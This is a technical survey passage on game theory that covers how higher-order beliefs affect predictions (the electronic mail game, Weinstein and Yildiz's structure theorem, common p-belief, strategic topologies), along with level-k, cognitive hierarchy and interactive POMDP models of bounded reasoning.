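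For example, suppose it is common knowledge that *θ* is 0.4. Changing General A's higher-order beliefs can make attacking A's only rationalizable action, even if A's lower-order beliefs stay the same. To preserve only the first-order belief, let A be certain that *θ* is 0.4 but also certain that B is certain it is 1.2. A is then certain that B must attack, so A attacks. To preserve the first two orders, let A be certain that *θ* is 0.4 and that B is certain of this too, but also certain that B thinks A is certain it is 1.2.

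These types violate Lipman's shared-support condition, so they could not come from a common prior. However, assuming a common prior does not solve the modeller's problem. Weinstein and Yildiz use Lipman's result about finite orders to find nearby types that have a common prior and still have only one rationalizable action.

### Choosing among equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, economists often add a rule for choosing among them, such as picking the one that is best for everybody. Suppose a modeller uses that rule to predict that both generals attack when *θ* is 0.4. The modeller has measured many orders of belief, but only finitely many and with some error, so the true situation may be the electronic mail game in which everyone holds. The same rule would predict holding there, since nothing else is rationalizable. A rule that favours the risk-dominant action fails in the same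 way in the game where everyone attacks.

Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that, under the richness assumption, a prediction is robust to errors about higher-order beliefs exactly when it holds for every rationalizable strategy. Any precision an equilibrium rule adds beyond rationalizability therefore comes from its assumption about the omitted orders. Their earlier paper, *Finite-Order Implications of Any Equilibrium* (2004), calls this a closing assumption and argues that it needs at least as much justification as the assumptions a model states openly.

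If a type in a finite model has only one rationalizable action, all types with sufficiently similar beliefs up to some finite order have that same unique action. Types with a single rationalizable action are also dense, so every type has others of this kind arbitrarily close to it. But Weinstein and Yildiz warn that density doesn't measure how common these types are, so it doesn't imply that most real situations have a unique solution.

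The theorem extends to repeated games. In *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, Weinstein and Yildiz show that for any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure alone, there are nearby types for whom those are the only rationalizable payoffs.

A modeller who knows how often different situations arise can do better. Suppose the enemy's weakness is equally likely to be common knowledge or to be the subject of the original electronic mail game, and the modeller then observes twenty orders of mutual knowledge. If half of all messages get lost, fewer than one exchange in a million gets that far, so common knowledge is almost certainly the right model. If 1% get lost, about 41% of exchanges get that far (half never start because the enemy is strong), so the electronic mail game still has a probability of about 0.29.

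Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris similarly considered only models in which the payoffs have a high prior probability of being as expected. In the generals' game, some of these models rule out attacking, but none rule out holding. As with Lipman's copied worlds, a low prior probability counts against a model only if the prior describes more than present beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz are interested in cases where it describes only present beliefs.

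### Games with continuous actions

The richness assumption can be dropped in games where each player picks a number from an interval, such as a price or a quantity, and has exactly one best response to any belief. Weinstein and Yildiz (2011), in *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games*, study such games and fix an equilibrium that covers all types from finite models. To find what types with given beliefs up to order *k* might do, the modeller collects every action that any type plays in this equilibrium and takes best responses *k* times. The result is exactly the set of actions played by types that share those *k* orders. The beliefs match exactly because there are no ties to break.

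Four firms with no production costs each choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output. If this is common knowledge, each firm produces 0.2 in equilibrium. If it were common knowledge that the price is 1.005 minus total output, each would produce 0.201. A firm that knows the true formula but is certain that the others all think the second formula is common knowledge expects them to produce 0.603 in total, so it produces half of the remaining 0.397, or 0.1985. A firm that knows the true formula but expects the others to reason this way produces 0.20225.

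Each additional order of belief multiplies the deviation from 0.2 by −1.5, because a firm cuts its output by half of any increase in its three rivals' total output. If a half-percent mistake about demand is thirteen orders up, the firm produces 0.005, which is close to shutting down. If the same mistake is fourteen orders up, the firm produces 0.492, almost the monopoly output of 0.5.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that with linear costs and enough firms, a modeller cannot rule out any output between zero and the monopoly level. This is true even if everybody knows the exact payoffs up to a very high order and it is common knowledge that the payoffs lie within an arbitrarily small range. With two firms, the deviation would halve with each order of belief. Weinstein and Yildiz's *Impact of higher-order uncertainty* gives a general condition under which the effect of the omitted orders shrinks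 exponentially.

### Objections and replies

Richness can be an unreasonable assumption. A bidder who loses an auction usually does not care how low the losing bid was, so a very low bid cannot be strictly better than every other losing bid. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that assuming richness amounts to relaxing every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs, which is often too demanding a test. He therefore studies what happens when a modeller relaxes only some of them.

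This objection limits where the theorem applies, which is useful to the modeller. In the generals' game, suppose it is common knowledge that *θ* is never above 1. Holding is then always a best response to holding, so no doubts can make attacking the only rationalizable action. Doubts can still rule out attacking if *θ* might be negative. The example with four firms shows that predictions can also be unstable without richness, since no firm there needs to have a dominant action in any state.

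The induction in the electronic mail game assumes common belief that both generals are rational. Lederman thinks the conclusion is absurd, and that this is a reason to reject some assumption of this kind. He remarks that two generals who had exchanged seventeen messages would struggle to explain to their queen why they had not attacked.

In his alternative model, with the loss rate changed from 10% to 1%, General A might be rash and attack after sending just one message, even though this loses about 0.51 on average. A sensible A attacks after sending two messages. One type of General B gives probability 0.6 to A being rash. After sending one message, this type of B gives probability 0.6 to a rash A and 0.4 × 0.4975 to a sensible A who has sent two messages. The total probability that A attacks is about 0.80, which is above 2/3, so B attacks. A sensible A who gives probability 0.6 to this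 type of B then has the same chance of success after sending two messages, and so attacks too. Lederman shows that models of this kind can include any finite number of orders of mutual certainty that both generals are rational.

I think this explains why sensible people might attack, but it does not make truncation safer. Weinstein and Yildiz (2004) point out that, except in cases with ties, uncertainty about payoffs beyond order *k* allows the same range of behaviour as uncertainty about rationality beyond order *k*. A general's choice in Lederman's model still depends on high-order beliefs, which now concern rashness as well as messages.

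### What people do in these games

Rubinstein found the prediction counterintuitive, and participants in experiments often do not follow it. Lederman cites a 2003 survey by Camerer and later experiments by Heinemann and colleagues, Kneeland, and Thomas and colleagues. In close variants of the electronic mail game, first-time players tend to choose the risky action fairly often after only a few messages. Because this evidence is about first attempts, it does not show what people would do after many rounds.

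The predictions of global games have done better in experiments. Harrison, in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, calls the experimental support for them strong, citing Heinemann and colleagues (2009) and Elbittar and colleagues (2014). But these results are weak evidence that people reason through many orders of belief, because Morris and Shin's shortcut gives the same cutoff. A player who treats the other's choice as a coin toss will attack when *θ* is above 1/2.

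The coin-toss rule cannot explain both sets of results. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, a general who followed it would hold in the electronic mail game as well. According to Lederman, the most popular explanation of why people attack there is that they follow only a few steps of the argument. If so, the orders that should stop them in theory may not affect their choice, but a modeller still has to find out where each person's reasoning stops and what that person assumes there.

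### Signs that a truncation is unsafe

A modeller can check for the following before relying on a truncated model:

- Several equilibria, or more generally several rationalizable actions. If only one action is rationalizable, small errors and sufficiently distant omitted orders cannot change the prediction. If several are, a rule for choosing among them relies on beliefs that nobody has measured.
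- States in which an action is dominant. Everybody may know that the actual state is not one of them, as both generals do after a single message has arrived. It is enough that somebody might think that somebody else might think such a state possible. The modeller should look for these states separately for each action, because the actions that have them are the ones that doubt can spread.
- Strong incentives to match others. With two actions, the modeller can compare the chance of matching that an action needs with the chance that a doubtful type can count on. In the electronic mail game these are 2/3 and 0.4975. With continuous actions, the question is how far a player's best response moves when everyone else moves by one unit. A movement of more than one unit in either direction is a warning, and with the four firms it was 1.5.
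- Long chains of types separated by a single unpredictable piece of information, such as one message or one neighbour's signal. More evidence about the state does not break such a chain if each player remains just as unsure about the next one.

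## Cases where finitely many orders are enough

In some games, higher orders of belief matter less and less, and a modeller can calculate how many to keep. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose a number between 0 and 1. Each wants to be close both to the state, which is 1 if good and 0 if bad, and to the other's number. The best choice for each is (1 − *r*) times the expected state plus *r* times the other's expected number, where *r* is between 0 and 1. If it is common belief that both choose this way, Ann can replace Bob's number with his rule, then replace her own number inside his rule, and so on. Once she has reached order *n*, her choice is

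(1 − *r*)(*E*₁ + *rE*₂ + *r*²*E*₃ + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹*E*ₙ) + *r*ⁿ*R*.

*E*₁ is Ann's expectation of the state, *E*₂ is her expectation of Bob's expectation of it, and so on. *R* covers all orders beyond *n*. Since *R* is an expectation of Ann's or Bob's number, it lies between 0 and 1, so the omitted orders can change Ann's choice by at most *r*ⁿ.

| *r* | Weight on the first order | Orders needed for an error below 0.01 |
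|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 459 |

Setting *R* to 1/2 halves the worst possible error, so six orders are enough at *r* = 0.5 and 38 at *r* = 0.9. Errors in the measured orders don't accumulate, because the weights on those orders add up to less than 1. If every measured expectation is off by at most 0.02, the choice changes by less than 0.02.

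The bound is for the worst case, and actual differences can be much smaller. After a good signal, the original Ann and the suspicious Ann from the enlarged list have the same first two orders of belief, so with *r* = 0.5 their choices can differ by at most 0.25. Solving the model for every type gives a choice of 0.683 for the original Ann and 0.681 for the suspicious one.

### Global stability

Weinstein and Yildiz derive a similar series for two firms that have no costs and face a price equal to an uncertain demand level *θ* minus total output. Each firm produces half its expectation of *θ*, minus a quarter of its expectation of the rival's expectation, plus an eighth of its third-order expectation, and so on. The first *k* orders determine its output to within 1/2ᵏ.

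The general condition, global stability under uncertainty, also covers nonlinear best responses. It concerns pairs of beliefs that a player might hold about the state and the opponents' actions, where both beliefs give the same probabilities to the states. The distance between two such beliefs is the average gap between the opponents' actions when the beliefs are paired up state by state to make that gap as small as possible. Global stability holds if there is a number *b* below 1 such that switching from one belief to the other never moves the player's best response by more than *b* times this distance.

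If *D* is the largest distance between any two actions that a player takes in equilibrium, then two types with the same first *k* orders of belief choose actions at most *bᵏD* apart. The proof is by induction:

1. With no orders in common, the actions differ by at most *D*, by definition.
2. Two types of Ann who agree up to order *k* give the same probabilities to each combination of the state and Bob's first *k* − 1 orders of belief. One can therefore pair the types of Bob that one Ann considers possible with those that the other does, so that the two Bobs in each pair agree up to order *k* − 1.
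3. By the previous round of the induction, the actions in each pair differ by at most *b*ᵏ⁻¹*D*. The two Anns' beliefs about Bob's action are then no further apart than that, so their best responses differ by at most *b* times as much.

When actions lie on an interval and payoffs are strictly concave in the player's own action, the modeller can test for global stability using second derivatives. For each opponent, the modeller divides the largest effect of the opponent's action on the player's marginal payoff by the slowest rate at which that marginal payoff falls as the player's own action increases. If these ratios add up to less than 1 for every player, global stability holds. For firms with linear demand and no costs, each rival contributes 1/2. Two firms therefore pass with *b* = 0.5, three just fail, and the four firms whose output was unstable fail with a sum of 1.5.

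A model can look stable without passing this test. In another of Weinstein and Yildiz's examples, a player's best response is the expected value of *θ* + *b* times the other's action. *θ* is normally distributed around 0, and each player sees a noisy signal *x* of it. The *k*th-order expectation of *θ* is *vᵏx*, where *v* is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more accurate signals. If *bv* is below 1, there is an equilibrium in which each player chooses *vx*/(1 − *bv*), which is 2*x* when *b* = 1.5 and *v* = 0.5. But the *k*th-order expectation enters the action with weight *b*ᵏ⁻¹, so an error in the tenth-order expectation alone changes the action by about 38 times the error. The sum of the weighted expectations converges only because the assumed signals make high-order expectations shrink faster than their weights grow.

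If best responses are always unique, global stability leaves each type with only one rationalizable action, so the structure theorem has no alternatives to apply to. However, Weinstein and Yildiz warn that their bound may require too many orders to be useful in practice.

### Common p-belief

Global stability fails in the generals' game because a general's best response jumps from holding to attacking as the chance of success passes 2/3. The modeller can instead ask how close the generals are to common knowledge, using the idea of common *p*-belief, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989. An event is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it probability at least *p*, everyone gives probability at least *p* to both the event being true and everyone believing it to this degree, and so on without end. When *p* = 1, this is common belief.

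To check this without going through the orders one by one, it is enough to find a set of situations in which everyone always gives probability at least *p* to the event being true and the situation belonging to the set. Each order then follows from the one before.

In the electronic mail game, whenever General A's first message has arrived, General B knows that the enemy is weak and that A sent a message. A is least confident that the message arrived after sending one and getting no reply, and then gives it a probability of 0.4975. So the enemy's weakness is common 0.4975-belief as soon as one message arrives. Further messages cannot raise this number. For common *p*-belief with any higher *p*, the A who has sent one message fails the requirement, which rules out the B who has received one, and so on through all the types.

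Attacking requires a 2/3 chance of success, so 0.4975 is too low. But if B never replies, a single delivered message makes the enemy's weakness common 0.99-belief, because A is 99% sure that it arrived and B knows that A sent it. The level of common belief therefore explains why the generals can coordinate after one message without replies but not after ten thousand with them.

If the enemy's weakness is common *p*-belief with *p* at least 2/3, there is an equilibrium in which both generals attack. If every type for which the weakness is common *p*-belief attacks, each has at least a 2/3 chance of success and does best to attack, whatever the other types do. The other types can then play an equilibrium among themselves.

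In other games, some players may be indifferent between their planned action and another. Following the plan is then only approximately optimal, but a player who does so loses at most 1 − *p* times the largest possible gain from deviating. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (Bergemann, Morris and Veiel, 2024) explains that Monderer and Samet and, separately, Kajii and Morris had earlier used this argument to carry an equilibrium from one model to a nearby one. Players keep their old strategies wherever it is nearly common knowledge that their beliefs are close to the old ones, and may do anything elsewhere.

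Common *p*-belief can also replace the assumptions about noise in a global game. Morris, Shin and Yildiz found in 2016 that the prediction is unique if there is common *p*-belief, for a suitable *p*, that everyone has uniform rank beliefs. With two players, this means each thinks the other is equally likely to be more or less optimistic than they are. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* extends the result to a continuum of players. A modeller who assumes common *p*-belief of uniform rank beliefs does not need to specify a common prior or signals.

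### Robust equilibria

A modeller who doesn't know how confident the players are in each other may still be willing to assume that the payoffs are very probably the ones in the model. In 1997 Kajii and Morris called an equilibrium robust if, whenever a common prior gives those payoffs high enough probability, there is an equilibrium in which the players almost always behave as they do in the original one.

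In the generals' game with a weak enemy, both holding is robust. A general with the usual payoffs does best to hold if the other holds with probability at least 1/3. Let *δ* be the prior probability that at least one general has unusual payoffs. Suppose we set aside the types with unusual payoffs, then any type that gives probability above 2/3 to the other general being a type already set aside, and keep repeating this second step. All the remaining types can hold.

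The situations lost in this way have a total prior probability of at most 2*δ*. A newly removed type has more than 2/3 of its probability in situations that were already lost, so less than 1/3 is in situations that its removal adds. Each removal therefore adds less than half the prior probability of the already lost situations that include the type. No situation counts towards two removals in this way, because it can count only when the second of its two types is removed. If the total loss is *X*, then *X* is at most *δ* + *X*/2, so *X* is at most 2*δ*. For example, if the payoffs are unusual with probability 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which both generals hold at least 98% of the time, however complicated their beliefs about each other are.

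For an action that needs the other player to match it with probability *p*, the same argument gives a bound of *δ*(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches 1/2. Attacking needs *p* = 2/3, so the argument gives no bound for it. Suppose that General A has a private reason never to attack with prior probability 0.01, and that the computers exchange messages only if A is willing. If 1% of messages are lost, a B who has received nothing thinks it slightly more likely that A is unwilling than that the message was lost. B therefore holds, and by the rest of the electronic mail argument nobody ever attacks, even though A is willing 99% of the time.

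The proof adds up probabilities under a single prior, so robustness in this sense protects only against doubts that have a common prior.

### When two types behave alike

So far the modeller has known which game the players are in. A model of beliefs might instead have to serve for many games. Dekel and colleagues define the strategic topology for this purpose. In it, a sequence of types approaches a given type if, in every finite game, the following are equivalent for each action:

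- The action is rationalizable for the given type.
- However small *ε* is, the action is *ε*-rationalizable for all types far enough along the sequence, meaning that it survives elimination when players accept actions that fall short of the best by up to *ε*.

The generals do not approach common knowledge in this sense as they exchange more messages. Attacking is rationalizable when the enemy's weakness is common knowledge, but in the electronic mail game it is rationalizable only if the generals will accept an expected loss of about 0.51, no matter how many messages have arrived.

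Only one half of the equivalence can fail. Dekel and colleagues show that what a model rules out carries over when enough orders of belief match. If an action falls short of being rationalizable by 0.3 in the model, it falls short by nearly that much for any type whose beliefs closely match the model's up to a high enough order. What the model allows may not carry over. In the generals' case, for example, attacking does not.

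They also prove that finite types, meaning types that belong to some finite type space, are dense in the strategic topology. So in any given game, every type has a finite type that behaves almost identically. Finite types with a common prior are not dense, so the approximating type cannot always have a common prior.

Chen and colleagues describe the same closeness in terms of beliefs. They begin with a stricter version, in which behaviour must converge at the same rate in all games whose payoffs stay within fixed limits. This happens exactly when beliefs of every order converge at the same rate. The result uses a specific measure of distance, in which two beliefs are within *δ* of each other if the probability one gives to any event is at most *δ* above the probability the other gives to the set of points within *δ* of that event. *Uniform topologies on types* (2010) had already proved that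 this convergence of beliefs is sufficient, and Chen and colleagues proved that it is also necessary.

By this measure, a general who sends one message and expects no reply is within 0.01 of common knowledge at every order. When replies are automatic, a general who has sent a hundred messages is just as close at low orders but far from common knowledge at higher ones.

The strategic topology allows the rate to vary between games, so fewer events matter. Chen and colleagues describe these events using frames. A frame sorts each player's types into finitely many groups so that a player's probabilities for the state and the other player's group determine the player's own group. For example, a frame can sort each general's types by whether the general has common 2/3-belief that the enemy is weak. A general has this common belief exactly when that general gives probability at least 2/3 to the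 event that the enemy is weak and the other general has it too. Types converge in the strategic topology exactly when, for every frame, their beliefs of all orders about its groups converge at the same rate.

A simpler test applies when the model is a finite type space. Types converge to a type in the model in the strategic topology exactly when their beliefs at each order approach that type's beliefs and they also come close to that type in what is common *p*-belief, for every event and every *p*. In particular, the real players must have common *p*-belief, with *p* near 1, that everyone's beliefs are close to beliefs in the model. For infinite models, passing this test is necessary for convergence but not sufficient.

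### Critical types

Ely and Pęski (2011), in *Critical Types*, call a type critical if its rationalizable actions are sensitive to assumptions about arbitrarily high orders of belief. They prove that a type is critical exactly when it has common belief in some non-trivial event, and that every type in commonly used type spaces is critical, so the orders a modeller omits can matter in all of these spaces.

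In every finite list of types, including Ann and Bob's, some event of this kind is common belief. Types that are not critical are generic in a topological sense, but Ely and Pęski concede that they may be inconvenient to use.

In some games, finitely many orders of belief are enough to predict what a critical type will do. For example, when Ann and Bob choose numbers with *r* = 0.5, Ann is a critical type, but seven orders determine her choice to within 0.01. The modeller has to check the particular game, because the usual type spaces don't guarantee that finitely many orders will be enough in every game.

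### Averages over a whole model

An economist studying a market, or a regulator deciding what information to publish, may care more about how often each outcome occurs than about one type. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel therefore compare information structures, each of which is a common prior over the states and the players' belief hierarchies.

Two information structures are within *ε* of each other if each of the two priors assigns probability at least 1 − *ε* to the event that the players have common (1 − *ε*)-belief that their hierarchies are within *ε* of some that occur in each structure. The distance between hierarchies here gives little weight to high orders, but the requirement of common belief controls them.

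Bergemann and colleagues prove that this is the weakest notion of closeness under which equilibrium outcomes vary continuously in every finite game. An outcome is a joint distribution of states and actions, and the equilibria may be approximate. The players may coordinate using private signals that carry no new information about the state or each other's beliefs, like the coins that Ann and Bob tossed. By this standard, the electronic mail game stays about 1/2 away from a model in which the enemy's strength is common knowledge, however reliable the computers are. In the half of cases where the enemy is weak, the players lack the necessary common belief.

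An information structure is called simple if it has finitely many types and no two types of the same player have the same first-order belief. Simple structures are dense, so any structure can be approximated by a simple one. To do this, one first merges types whose hierarchies are very close, which leaves finitely many types. Some of these may still share a first-order belief. In Lipman's copied model, for example, the owner gives the low value probability 2/3 in both of her first two cells, although her second-order beliefs differ. A very weak extra signal about the asset can separate such types, changing the probabilities to, say, 0.666 and 0.667. Each player's first-order belief then identifies her type, and therefore her whole hierarchy, with hardly any change to the game.

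This makes it easier to search for a good information structure. If every combination of actions is strictly best for all players in some state, a designer can use simple structures alone to get as close as desired to the best achievable result, even when expecting the players to choose the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. But the theorem doesn't mean that measuring real people's first-order beliefs reveals the rest of their hierarchies, because the differences in first-order belief that identify types in a simple structure are too small for any questionnaire to detect.

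Some models need no separate check of the higher orders. If the players' types are independent, or if the list of hierarchies is finite and only the probabilities are in doubt, closeness reduces to the ordinary closeness of two probability distributions. The difficulties arise when a model has at least two players, at least two states, no limit on the number of types, and types that are correlated but not perfectly.

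### Recording only what matters in one game

When the game is fixed, much of a belief hierarchy is irrelevant to what a player might do. Gossner and Veiel show in *Strategic Type Spaces* how much of it a modeller has to keep. For each type, they record which actions survive each round of elimination. For the generals, the record is either "attack or hold" forever, or "attack or hold" for some number of rounds and "hold" from then on. A modeller can therefore replace an infinite sequence of probability distributions with a single number, the round that eliminates attacking, if one does.

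In any finite game, all the possible records can be generated by a finite automaton, a diagram with finitely many nodes, each labelled with a set of actions, and arrows showing which node can follow which. The generals' diagram has two nodes, "attack or hold" and "hold". A record can stay at the first or move to the second, but it can't move back. Other games need more nodes. In one of Gossner and Veiel's examples, two players gain by matching actions *a* and *b* in the good state, but in the bad state *b* is dominant for player 1 and *a* for player 2. The doubts then alternate between the players, so player 1 can lose *a* only in odd rounds and *b* only in even ones.

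In *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability*, Gossner and Veiel prove that for any finite game and any common prior, a model with a common prior and countably many types reproduces the exact probability of each combination of state and records. Countably many types are enough because a finite set of actions can shrink only finitely many times, so the sets and the rounds in which they shrink describe the whole record.

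The records themselves can almost serve as the types of the smaller model, but merging types is delicate in two ways.

The record has to include the rounds of elimination, because merging types that have the same final set of actions can change which actions are rationalizable. Suppose the enemy is strong with prior probability 0.01 and 1% of messages get lost. By the electronic mail argument, holding is still the only rationalizable action for every type. But if the modeller merges all of each general's types because they have the same final set, each merged general knows only that the enemy is weak with probability 0.99, and attacking becomes rationalizable again.

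With three or more actions, even the full record can lose too much information. In another example, action *a* pays 0 if the opponent plays *z* and 1 otherwise, action *b* pays 0 if the opponent plays *y* and 1 otherwise, and action *c* always pays 2/3. A player who is sure that the opponent will choose from *x* and *y* never does best with *c*, because *a* is certain to pay 1. A player who is sure that the opponent will choose from *x* and *z* never does best with *c* either, because *b* is certain to pay 1. But a merged type that thinks these two cases equally likely can expect *y* in the first and *z* in the second. Then *a* and *b* are each worth 1/2, so *c* is best. Gossner and Veiel avoid this by adding a tag that separates such beliefs whenever the set of surviving actions changes. Tags are unnecessary when each player has two actions.

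A finite model cannot reproduce the generals' records exactly, since attacking can disappear in any round, but it can approximate the frequencies of states and final sets of actions. The modeller keeps each type's final set and its tagged record for the first *M* rounds, and merges types that agree on both. The error is at most the probability that some player's set changes after round *M*.

In the original electronic mail game, where the enemy is strong half the time, an exchange in which the computers send *m* messages takes *m* + 1 rounds to settle. Bringing the error below 0.01 takes *M* = 7 if half of all messages get lost, and *M* = 391 if 1% do. As with *r*, a finite depth is always enough, but it can be too large to be practical.

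### One game or all games, one type or an average

These results are compatible with the structure theorem because they address different questions, which differ partly in whether the game is fixed. For every *r* below 1, some finite number of orders determines Ann's choice to within 0.01, but no single number works for all such *r*, because the number needed grows without limit as *r* approaches 1. Weinstein and Yildiz use this distinction to explain why Morris reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2002 about a class of games that satisfy global stability. He asked for a worst-case guarantee, while they keep the game fixed.

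The approximation theorems also guarantee only that some finite model works. The structure theorem concerns other finite models, which match the same low orders of belief but give different predictions. A modeller who has measured only the low orders cannot tell which kind of model they have built.

A model can be right on average but wrong about a particular type. Suppose the generals' computers lose 1% of messages and stop after 500. The general who sends the last message expects no reply and is 99% sure that it arrived, and a general who receives it knows that the other sent it. These two types can rationally attack, while every other type has to hold. Without the limit, every type has to hold, including generals who have exchanged 500 messages.

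The generals' beliefs match through hundreds of orders in the two models, which differ only in what is possible after the 500th message. The computers send that message in only 0.33% of cases, so a modeller who wants to know how often the generals attack can use either model. But someone advising two generals who have just exchanged 500 messages would have to find out whether the computers stop there.

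## Building and solving models whose players stop at a finite order

A player who stops reasoning after two or three orders still needs some expectation of what the other players will do. Most models of finite depth start from a level-0 player, who follows a fixed rule without reasoning about anyone else. The modeller finds the best response to that rule, then the best response to players who respond in that way, and so on up to the depth required. No player in such a model responds to someone who is responding to them, so the modeller never has to search for an equilibrium. But the level-0 rule is a closing assumption that stands in for every omitted order of belief, so Weinstein and Yildiz's demand that modellers justify such assumptions applies to it too.

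### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

The usual test case is a guessing game. Everyone in a large group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so a guess above 66.7 makes no sense. If everybody sees this, a guess above 44.4 makes no sense either, and repeating the argument leaves only 0.

In the level-*k* model, which Rosemarie Nagel applied to this game in 1995, level-0 players guess at random and average 50. Level-1 players expect everyone else to be at level 0, so they guess two thirds of 50, or 33.3. Level-2 players expect everyone else to be at level 1 and guess 22.2. A level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

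In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, players expect the others to be a mix of all the levels below their own. The modeller decides how common each level is, usually with a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the mean level. A level-*k* player ignores levels *k* and above and scales up the remaining shares to add up to 1. With a mean of 1.5, level 1 is 1.5 times as common as level 0, so a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Suppose the players are trying to guess two-thirds of the average guess, level-0 guesses average 50, and level-1 players guess 33.3. The level-2 player then expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

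| Level | Share of players | Guess under level-k | Guess in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

At higher levels the level-k guesses fall towards 0, while the guesses in the hierarchy settle at 22.3. That is also the best guess for somebody who knows the true shares, so the deepest players in the hierarchy, unlike deep level-k players, are nearly right about everyone else. If level-k players came in the shares shown, two thirds of the average guess would be 20.2, and the level-2 guess would be closest.

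A single formula covers both level-*k* and the cognitive hierarchy. Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*, let a level-*k* player weight each lower level *h* by its true share times *p*ᵏ⁻ʰ, where *p* is between 0 and 1. At *p* = 1 this is the cognitive hierarchy, and as *p* approaches 0 all the weight moves to the level just below, which gives level-*k*. At *p* = 0.5 the level-2 guess is 25. They interpret *p* as how selectively people see each other, for example through a leaderboard that shows mostly players of similar skill. A modeller can also vary *p* to check how much a prediction depends on the choice between the two models.

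*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) shows that level-*k* play always survives *k* rounds of the elimination that defines rationalizability, and that fixing the level-0 rule selects one surviving action at each level, apart from ties. In the guessing game, two rounds leave every guess from 0 to 44.4, and a level-2 player picks 22.2 from that range only because the level-0 mean is set at 50.

### How much depends on level 0

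Every guess in the table is proportional to the level-0 mean. A guess of 22.2 could come from a level-2 player who thinks level-0 players average 50, or from a level-1 player who thinks they average 33.3.

Saying that level 0 plays at random does not fully specify its behaviour, because the probabilities depend on how the modeller lists the options. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) assumes that level 0 picks with equal probability from a finite list of strategies for the whole game. Suppose the list for a repeated prisoner's dilemma is "always cooperate", "always defect" and "cooperate first, then copy the other player". Level 0 then cooperates in the first round with probability 2/3, whereas choosing between the two actions with equal probability would give 1/2. Adding another strategy to the list would change the probability again.

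What level-0 players do and what others believe they do are separate assumptions. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) distinguishes them, and also distinguishes the actual share of players at each level from what players at each level believe about those shares. It notes that from level 3 upwards, players need beliefs about other players' beliefs about levels. The cognitive hierarchy model specifies these beliefs by assuming that everyone works from the same shares. If a level-3 player instead thought that level-2 players expect only level-0 opponents, the level-3 guess would be 25.3 rather than 23.9. The model therefore still faces a regress of beliefs about beliefs, now about levels rather than states of nature, and the modeller again ends it by assumption.

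One way to test a prediction is to vary the doubtful assumptions across all possibilities. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, do this for finite two-player games. If players may hold any beliefs about the distribution of lower levels, and the level-0 rule may be anything, the model rules out only dominated actions. The cognitive hierarchy rules out no more in generic games when both the level-0 rule and the distribution of levels can vary. The predictions are tighter if each player is certain that the other is exactly one level lower. They can even be tighter than those from two rounds of elimination, because all players reason from the same level-0 rule.

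The same exercise in the guessing game gives these ranges for a level-2 player:

| What the modeller assumes | Possible guesses |
|---|---|
| Level-0 mean of 50, all others at level 1 | 22.2 |
| Any level-0 mean, all others at level 1 | 0 to 44.4 |
| Any level-0 mean, hierarchy with mean level 1.5 | 0 to 53.3 |
| Any level-0 mean, any mixture of levels 0 and 1 | 0 to 66.7 |

The last row excludes only what one round of elimination excludes, so all the remaining precision comes from the assumptions about level 0 and the mixture.

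Other games are less sensitive to how level 0 is specified. Suppose two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. If level 0 always asks for 20, level 1 does best to ask for 19. If level 0 picks at random, 19 is still the best choice, with an expected payoff of 19 + 20 × 0.1 = 21. But this robustness depends on the game's particular rules. *General Social Agents* (2025) applied a cognitive hierarchy with a fixed mean level to modestly reworded versions of this game, and the predicted distributions varied strikingly. A modeller therefore has to check sensitivity to level 0 again for each new game.

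Liu and Ziegler also separate a player's level, which describes whom she expects to face, from her order of reasoning, which describes how far she assumes that people are rational. A player who guesses 22.2 must believe both that the others are at level 1 and that level-1 players choose best responses. Without the second belief, she has no particular expectation about what level-1 players will guess, and she could guess anything up to 66.7. A player who can follow the argument all the way to 0 will still guess 33.3 if she thinks that everybody else is guessing at random.

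### Interactive POMDPs

Level-k players choose once. In a longer interaction, an agent can also learn about the others from what they do, and they can learn about the agent. In 2005 Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended the standard model of a single agent acting under uncertainty to cover this. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent cannot see the state of the world directly, gets a noisy observation after each action, and updates a probability distribution over states. In an interactive POMDP, the distribution also covers models of the other agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make the nesting finite and solve it from the bottom up:

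1. A level-0 agent treats the other agent's actions as random noise in the environment. Its problem is an ordinary POMDP.
2. A level-1 agent considers several candidate level-0 models of the other agent, each with its own beliefs, payoffs and sensors. The modeller solves the POMDP of each candidate to find out what it would do. With those predictions filled in, the level-1 problem is a POMDP as well.
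3. A level-2 agent considers candidate level-1 models, and so on.

Updating is also recursive. For each combination of a state and a candidate, the agent works out what the candidate would have done, how the state would have changed, what the candidate would then have observed, and what it would now believe. The agent then reweights the combinations by how well they fit its own latest observation.

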